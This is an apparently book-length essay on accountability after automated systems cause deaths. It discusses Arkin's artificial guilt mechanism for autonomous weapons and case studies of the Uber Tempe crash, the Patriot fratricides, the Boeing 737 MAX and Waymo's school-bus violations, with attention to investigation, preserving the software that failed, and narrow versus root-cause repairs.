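There is a case for this, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths that commanders foresee but don't intend, and a robot that disarmed itself after each lawful strike would be of little use. But an officer can still feel agent-regret over a death he foresaw and judged unavoidable.

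The adaptor also responds the same way whatever went wrong. The helicopter's first strike might have killed civilians because the blast was bigger than expected, because the map was out of date, or because somebody walked into the street after the bomb had left the aircraft. Switching to a smaller weapon reduces the blast but does little to help if the map is out of date. In the simulation, the missile that replaced the bombs also killed civilians. A smaller weapon would not have saved the farmer either, because the sentry misidentified him and a smaller bullet would still have killed him.

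Switching off a robot's weapons can endanger anyone it is protecting. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, allow for robots that defend soldiers under attack. If such a robot reached its maximum guilt level an hour before an ambush, it could not fire to defend them. Even a partial restriction could matter, because the remaining weapons might be much less effective. In the Georgia Tech team's invented weapon data, a guided bomb had a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20% and the chain gun 2%.

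The obvious remedy is a human override, which Arkin allows if the operators explicitly take responsibility and accept an external review. Arkin and colleagues want two people to separately authorise any override that lets a robot fire against its ethical constraints, with a message sent to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can tell the robot to hold fire. The stricter rule for firing is sensible for preventing massacres, but it is slow for soldiers who are already under attack.

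### Arkin's case for artificial guilt

Arkin's wider argument starts from how badly people behave in war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Mistreatment was more common among those who were angry. A robot needn't be angry or afraid, and it can hold its fire when unsure because it doesn't have to protect itself.

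Arkin praised robots for lacking emotions, but he wanted to add guilt because it restrains behavior. He drew on psychologists who distinguish guilt, which concerns a particular bad act and prompts people to put things right, from shame, which condemns the whole person. The adaptor captures guilt's restraint better than its focus on a particular act or the urge to put things right, because a running total doesn't distinguish one act from another. Shame might even be the closer analogy for a machine, since the fault that killed the farmer lay partly in the classifier itself and would have been there even if he had not been killed.

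Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports an online survey in which 49% of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, and 75% were against anger. The typical respondent was a young, highly educated man who liked robots, so the figures are weak evidence of what a bereaved family would want.

Arkin's team built a prototype "responsibility advisor" as a practical reply to Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes. It shows the operator the mission's obligations to use force, requires him to accept each one, and finally has him type his name. This resembles the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens proposed, except that the operator sees the obligations before he signs. Arkin and colleagues admit that it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

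The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised the related problem that an operator can't predict a machine that learns. Arkin and Ulam respond by keeping opaque learning out of the ethical components. The adaptor may change only written rules that people can inspect, and only between missions, and the operator must be told about the changes before the robot goes out again. This is a good answer for the adaptor, but it doesn't cover the classifier the adaptor relies on to identify who has died.

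In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin was confronted with the worry that commanders would turn the limits off. He agreed that they could, and said that a commander can also tell human troops to do something unethical. He accepts that the adaptor's settings need work, but says every change it makes during a mission leaves the robot less destructive, which he thinks is better than having no such mechanism.

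### After the prototype

The project's final report calls the guilt mechanism a proof of concept. The Army paid $300,000 for the whole three-year project, less than any of Arkin's earlier defence grants. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use the results. No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with anything like the adaptor.

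Arkin's interest in moral emotions moved towards civilian robots. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to extend the work to compassion, sympathy and remorse in machines that look after children or old people. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) considered how a robot should choose when ethical theories recommend different actions.

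DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since returned to the ethics of autonomous weapons, mainly to measure it. It announced seven contracts to develop tests of whether such weapons can follow human ethical norms (DARPA, 2024). Arkin and Wagner worked on one approach with two engineers from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and scoring it. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it barely complies with the law, and added letters mark ethical abilities beyond that. Their example is again the convoy, the hospital and the taxi. The score is meant to help commanders decide whether to deploy a weapon, and the proposal includes no guilt variable to restrain the weapon afterwards.

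## What an investigation is for: the Tempe crash of 2018

Arkin and Ulam's robot could register that a strike had killed more civilians than predicted, but it couldn't find out why. Its designers left that to people conducting an after-action review. After a real death, several inquiries with different purposes usually run at the same time, and a family that expects one to serve the purpose of another will be disappointed.

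### Who investigates, and who can speak freely

The after-action review is the quickest. A day or two after the farmer's death, the sentry's crew would meet with their sergeant and perhaps an engineer, and by the weekend the operator might have three screens instead of eight. A safety investigation also aims to prevent another death, but outsiders run it, often for more than a year, and keep it separate from blame and liability. In a military command investigation, a commander appoints an officer to establish the facts, and the officer may find someone at fault and recommend discipline. The courts decide whether anyone committed a crime and whether anyone owes the family money.

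| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it can conclude | What the public sees | Protection for candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-action review | The team involved | What to do differently | Usually nothing | Custom only |
| Safety investigation | An independent agency | Causes and recommendations, without blame | A full report and much of the evidence | Partial: limits on using the report in court |
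| Military command investigation | An officer whom the commander appoints | Facts, fault and recommended discipline | Whatever the military releases | Weak: statements can lead to punishment |
| Criminal trial | Prosecutors, before a court | Guilt or acquittal | The trial and verdict | A right to silence, but no protection for what a suspect does say |
| Civil claim | The relatives and their lawyers | Liability and damages | The judgment, or very little after a private settlement | Almost none: witnesses answer under oath |

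Candour matters because the most useful facts are often embarrassing. Suppose the sentry's operator knows that every crew mutes the alert tone on busy nights because it sounds so often. He might mention this to colleagues if he trusts his sergeant. He would be unwise to tell an officer who can recommend his punishment, and his lawyer would advise him not to tell the police. The army might then retrain the classifier without learning about the muted tone. The US Air Force deals with this problem after aircraft crashes by running two inquiries, one that promises witnesses confidentiality and another that produces a report for release.

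Secrecy also has a drawback, because an inquiry that the family can't read does little to acknowledge the death. Commanders largely decide how much of a command investigation to release, and the US military has withheld its report on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that carries out safety investigations. FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, then the agency's chairman, described its entire purpose as learning from tragic events to prevent more of them. NTSB investigations have no opposing parties and assign no fault, and Congress has barred lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages. This gives the company limited protection, because the family's lawyers can still demand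 its records and question its engineers, and the bar does not apply to prosecutions.

The NTSB can't order anyone to change anything. After its Tempe investigation, it sent recommendations to the federal road safety regulator and said in the covering letter that it would appreciate a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Just before ten at night on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car. This account relies mainly on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

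The SUV was an autonomous system that Uber was still testing, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Its development relied partly on machine learning, but people wrote the design rules that turned out to matter most.

Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB thought the methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgment. Her death was still wrongful in the sense used here. Arizona drivers must take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, and a driving system that runs over people in plain view isn't serving its purpose.

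The SUV carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and nothing was between her and the SUV.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected her to do | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the SUV's way | 44.3 |
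| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still | 44.6 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still | 44.8 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Move along the next lane | 44.8 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stay still or move along the next lane, by turns | 44.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still | 44.6 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Move along the next lane | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the SUV's lane | 43.8 |
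| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be in the SUV's path | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Be in the SUV's path | 40.5 |

The SUV had begun to slow slightly by 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The changing labels did so much damage because of how the software predicted movement. In its simplest form, a prediction is

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + v\tau$$

where $x(t)$ is where the object is now, $v$ is its velocity, and $\hat{x}(t+\tau)$ is where it should be after a further time $\tau$. The software needs at least two positions to calculate a velocity. Whenever the label changed, Uber's system discarded the object's earlier positions and, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains, treated Herzberg as a brand new object. With one position and no velocity, it predicted that she would stay where she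 was.

When a label lasted long enough for the system to rebuild a history, its predictions were still wrong because it assigned each kind of object a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to travel along the lane. The system therefore predicted that Herzberg would stand still or move up the road beside the SUV, while she was walking steadily across the road.

The system could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and it trained those operators on a closed course with motorised dummies.

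### The brakes

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object, but 0.3 seconds later it determined that it no longer could. This counted as an emergency under Uber's definition, which was that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression," because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't warn the operator when the delay began.

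After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard to make an impact less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the pause alone would have helped only modestly. If the SUV had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's own limits, it would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach its full strength of 7 m/s². Uber later raised the limit on this buildup to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties.

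The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a real car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

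### The operator and her employer

With both automatic braking systems held back, avoiding the crash depended on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up one second before impact, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

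Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the Uber tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it. Even an investigation that assigns no blame can't count on a candid answer from someone who may face prosecution, so the machine's records help.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her behaviour to "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Better automation strengthens this tendency, because people see fewer failures and have less reason to watch.

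Uber could have expected an operator to use a phone while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second person in each car, partly to run more cars. Its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no background in safety management.

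### Three levels of cause

The immediate cause was that, in the final six seconds, the software never recognised a pedestrian and Vasquez wasn't watching the road. The design cause was the choices that made those failures deadly, such as discarding the tracking history, suppressing the brakes and relying on one person to make up for both. The organisational cause was that Uber had nobody whose main job was to question those choices.

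Retraining the detector would have fixed only part of the immediate cause, and repairs limited to immediate causes have failed elsewhere. If Uber had trained it on thousands more night-time pictures of people pushing bicycles, the detector might have steadily recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The system might then have predicted her path from her movement, and she might have lived. But Vasquez would still have been watching her show, and the system would still have discarded the history of the next object whose label kept changing, perhaps a man pushing a shopping trolley.

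The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls this ranking inexplicable because the NTSB itself had explained why an operator would stop paying attention after so many uneventful trips.

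Green has a point, because a company that relies on a person to do what people are known to do badly has made a design error. But the NTSB's ranking doesn't match its recommendations. Its one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a safety management system, a formal way of identifying and controlling risks across the company. The other five went to regulators, the state of Arizona and an association of motor vehicle officials. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but anyone who reads only its line about probable cause will come away blaming Vasquez.

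### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- **The software** now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could expect a pedestrian to cross anywhere.
- **The brakes** no longer waited a second, and could act just to soften a collision. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.
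- **The operators** worked in pairs again, with longer training and at most four hours a shift in the driver's seat. A camera system sounded a chime when the one in that seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- **The company** created a separate safety department under experienced managers and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

Uber phased out action suppression, first shortening it to less than a second while checking for false alarms. It reported no increase in false alarms, but only at 25 mph, and violent braking is a greater concern at 45 mph.

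Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and started braking with more than four seconds left, which prevented the simulated collision.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers developed the new version knowing how the old one had failed. Replaying an old recording has its usual limits, but they matter less here because the SUV would have braked while Herzberg was still far away. The new version also differed from the old one in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change saved her in the simulation.

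### How Uber does on the test of remorse

Prosecutors didn't charge Uber with a crime (Streetsblog California, *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash*, 2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on confidential terms within two weeks of the crash, so no civil court decided whether the company was liable.

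With one point for each part of the test set out earlier, Uber's response earns about two and a half out of five.

Uber gets half a point for acknowledging the wrong. In November 2019 the company said it regretted the crash that killed Herzberg, but it did not say that it had wronged her.

Uber also gets half credit for taking responsibility. It suspended its tests a week before Arizona's governor ordered a suspension, and it paid outsiders to examine the whole division when it could have dismissed Vasquez and carried on. But unlike Vasquez, it never had to accept responsibility in court.

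The pause in testing was disruptive, and operators lost their jobs when Uber closed its Tempe operation, but neither fact shows that the organisation suffered over what had happened to Herzberg.

The settlement made partial amends. It came quickly, which must have spared the husband and daughter years of litigation, but because it was private, the public could not learn from it what the company thought it owed the family.

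Uber earns the full point for change because it dealt with all three levels of cause. It had promised to complete the new safety management system by 2024, but in January 2021 it sold the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. Keeping that promise then depended on Aurora, which had not made it.

It is hard to judge whether Uber did any of this for the right reasons. The crash was news around the world, so nobody can know what the company would have done about a death that went unreported.

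### Keeping the version that killed

The whole Volvo test fleet ran the same software as the SUV that hit and killed Herzberg. Replacing it quickly is the obvious way to protect other pedestrians, but an organisation should first make a complete copy of the version that was running during the crash.

Investigators need that copy of the old software to find the cause. They can use it to repeat the failure, then change one thing at a time. For Tempe, they could have run the old software with only a better detector, then with only the tracking history restored, then with only the brakes changed. These tests would have answered the question that Uber's simulation left open. Investigators can also run the same tests on the old and new versions to look for regressions, and outsiders can use the copy to check the company's account.

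A learned model is harder to recreate than ordinary code. A programmer may be able to rewrite a deleted rule, but engineers who have overwritten a model's weights usually can't recreate them exactly, even with the same training pictures, because the result depends on random starting values and the order of the pictures during training. To reproduce what a car registered, engineers also need its maps, settings and calibration. Uber had recalibrated the SUV's sensors five days before the crash, so a copy of the software from another car might not have reproduced what this one registered.

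Keeping a copy doesn't have to delay the repair much. Once engineers have copied the files and the machine's memory, they can update every other car that night and leave the damaged one untouched.

European law partly requires this. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems. When a person dies, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must notify the authorities as soon as it suspects that the system was responsible, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. It must then investigate and take corrective action. Under paragraph 6, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

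The provider only has to inform the authorities, and doesn't need their permission. The restriction also applies to investigations that alter the system. A company might argue that it can install an emergency update before informing them, because the update is corrective action, which the same paragraph requires. A duty to keep a copy would have been simpler and stricter.

Article 73 also combines purposes that the NTSB keeps separate. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports both as an early warning system and as a way to hold providers accountable. A company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason to write cautiously.

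Whether Article 73 applies yet is disputed. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026 (EUR-Lex) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the law postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

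The wording implies that Article 73 has applied since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* adopts this reading for one group of regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting. The bank's reading fits the wording less well but makes practical sense, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a company can reasonably ask whether it has a high-risk system to report on.

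Even once Article 73 fully applies, it won't cover a crash like the one in Tempe. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. The amending law does the same for machinery, though the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so an army that overwrote the sentry's memory the morning after the farmer's death would not violate the Act.

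## Narrow patches: when the first repair leaves the cause in place

If the guard who shot the farmer resolved never again to shoot a man with a hoe, nobody would think he had changed much, because he might still shoot a man with a rake. Organisations often repair machines just as narrowly. Soon after a death, they usually know what the machine did but not why, and they are under pressure to act, so they make whatever change would have saved the last victim.

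A narrow patch stops the same incident from recurring but leaves its cause in place. Raising the sentry's threshold is a narrow patch, because the district office still wouldn't be sending its permits to the army. A temporary restriction, such as having soldiers take over the firing from the sentries, limits what the machine may do while people look for the cause, but it repairs nothing. Repairing the cause also prevents the deaths that would have come next. Here, that requires at least giving somebody the job of entering permits.

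In the 1970s the organisational theorist Chris Argyris drew a similar distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. His example of single-loop learning was a thermostat that turns on the heat when the room gets colder than 68°F, which corrects the error but leaves the setting alone. Double-loop learning would mean questioning whether 68 was the right setting, and more generally the goals and assumptions that produced an error. After the farmer's death, single-loop learning would lead the army to look for a threshold that would have spared him, while double-loop learning would lead it to question why anyone in the strip at night counts as an intruder. Argyris thought organisations were much worse at double-loop learning, partly because somebody has to tell the people in charge that their plans rest on a mistake.

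Not every death calls for double-loop learning. If the only fault is a loose camera, reviewing the purpose of the sentries would waste time. But a team can't tell which kind of problem it has until it has looked for the cause, and a patch that seems to work makes that search feel less urgent.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer uses written criteria to classify what the radar detects, and it doesn't learn. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is a decision-support system, because an operator has to approve each shot. It is autonomous in automatic mode, when it fires unless an operator stops it.

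On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the soldiers' display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) check, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The ministry describes the decision as theirs, so Patriot was working as a decision-support system.

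The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, when they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the soldiers to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. That clears the soldiers, but it also means another crew following the same procedures might do the same.

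Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on the problem, thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. The measure resembled a temporary restriction but left automatic mode on, so it would work only if whoever made the launchers ready had already checked the target and meant to fire.

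On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado, a battalion's system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge of the battalion's engagements, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director wanted them to be prepared, and either didn't know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. Patriot fired within seconds, this time autonomously. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

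There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference and thinks the interceptor's own seeker then found the nearby F/A-18. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says instead that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself as a missile. On either account, the second look never took place. CNA found that the operator gave the order without examining the track, even though an early-warning aircraft had been reporting the F/A-18s as friendly. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a local television investigation, reported that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen similar false missiles before the war and that nobody had warned the other crews.

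The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found problems well beyond the launchers. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had ever resolved to fix it properly. Patriot batteries, early-warning aircraft and Navy ships didn't reliably share what they detected. The Army had designed Patriot's procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which crews have little choice but to trust the computer. But in this war the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

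The Board estimated that Patriot, with some 60 batteries deployed, had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If it got one in a million wrong, two million chances would produce two such mistakes on average, which is how many there were. The proportion looks much worse from a crew's side, because two of the 11 supposed missiles Patriot engaged during the war were friendly aircraft. The standby order didn't address the assumption that most needed questioning, which was that crews should trust the system.

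After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote, about 14 years after this emergency measure.

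One part of a broader repair, marking return corridors, might have taken only days. These are routes on which batteries would expect friendly aircraft. Planners had not set any up, and both CNA and the Board saw them as a useful protection. The Board also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control, which would take longer, and it did not expect Patriot to finish merging into a better-connected successor until around 2015.

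The Army did make wider changes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) expresses regret for the three deaths and lists changes including satellite radios for battalions and software that identifies aircraft better. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong. The Army began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but it didn't lengthen training much, and tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003.

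An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, White's father, a former combat pilot, agreed that the soldiers weren't to blame. Hawley had warned about overtrusting Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. When he later gave the paper to the officer who led the inquiry, one of the investigators told him it had predicted everything that went wrong.

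### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots fly the Boeing 737 MAX, but one automated system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could move part of the tail without their approval. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn. If the single sensor it relied on indicated that the nose was too high for the airflow, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.

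On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff and harshly critical of both Boeing and its regulator.

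Boeing sent airlines a bulletin eight days after the crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive the next day. Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant switching off its electric motor with two cutout switches, but didn't mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of. The FAA's administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied that the cockpit warnings looked quite different from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would be slow to recognise the problem. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information.

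This repair left the aircraft unchanged and relied on the pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. Boeing had assumed four seconds would be enough. Yet years earlier, according to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The committee also cites 2016 research in which startled pilots needed 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

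The bulletin listed signs that pilots should look for, including an alert that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. A software fault stopped this alert from working on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017 and had planned to correct it in 2020.

FlightGlobal reports that the FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December 2018, assuming a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Without a fix, the FAA projected 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing 737 Max crashes without a fix* (2019) notes that the aircraft still kept flying.

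Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft, but the FAA's projection covered decades and a much larger fleet than the one then flying. Spreading the crashes evenly over 30 years, the short end of the FAA's range, gives

$$\frac{15.4}{4{,}800 \times 30} \approx 0.0001 \text{ crashes per aircraft per year}$$

Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, so the projection implied roughly a 1% chance of a crash over the next 14 weeks. An official who believed that figure could reasonably have kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on new software. But the fleet had already lost one aircraft, and the figure was only as reliable as the guesses about pilots behind it. Independent reviewers later criticised the FAA's method for using subjective judgments instead of data.

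At the end of those 14 weeks, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in clear weather six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The patch had failed to prevent even a repeat of the same incident. Another sensor had failed and MCAS had again pushed the nose down. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had used the cutout switches, as the directive required, but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand.

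In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS, which gave the agency its first complete picture of how the system worked. FAA managers still had the draft when the second aircraft crashed. The draft concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations, so finishing the review sooner might not have saved anyone.

Double-loop learning would have required Boeing to question one of its main aims for the 737 MAX, that pilots of older 737s shouldn't need simulator training to fly it. Avoiding that training made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt, and the aim gave Boeing a reason to downplay MCAS. Three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was still proposing to teach pilots about MCAS through written material alone.

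Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020) recalls that people at first expected a simple software fix to return it to service quickly. It did not return until November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overpower it. The FAA also made simulator training compulsory, which Boeing had originally aimed to avoid. Repairing the cause kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Accepting that delay in November 2018 would have been very expensive, but Boeing and the FAA had to accept it anyway after another 157 people had died.

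### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found from cameras on its school buses that Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on machine learning, kept driving past them while they were displaying their stop signals. Nobody died in these incidents, but children could have. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying these signals and stay stopped.

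Government Technology quotes the district's letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October after a similar incident in Atlanta. The district had documented 19 violations since the school year began. Five of them came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had written to say that software updates were in place. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

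Waymo blamed a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. In December it issued a recall, the formal notice of a safety defect that US law requires. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered versions from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Waymo therefore seems to have already made the repair when it issued the recall.

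Some of the five November violations may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, so they are weak evidence that it failed. Later violations are harder to explain this way. *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (Community Impact, 2025) reports a 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district that the problem was fixed. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

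Fourteen of those 24 violations happened in the roughly eleven school weeks before Waymo's assurance, and ten in the roughly seven school weeks after it. The numbers are small, and Waymo may have had more cars on the road by winter, but they show no sign that the update made violations less frequent.

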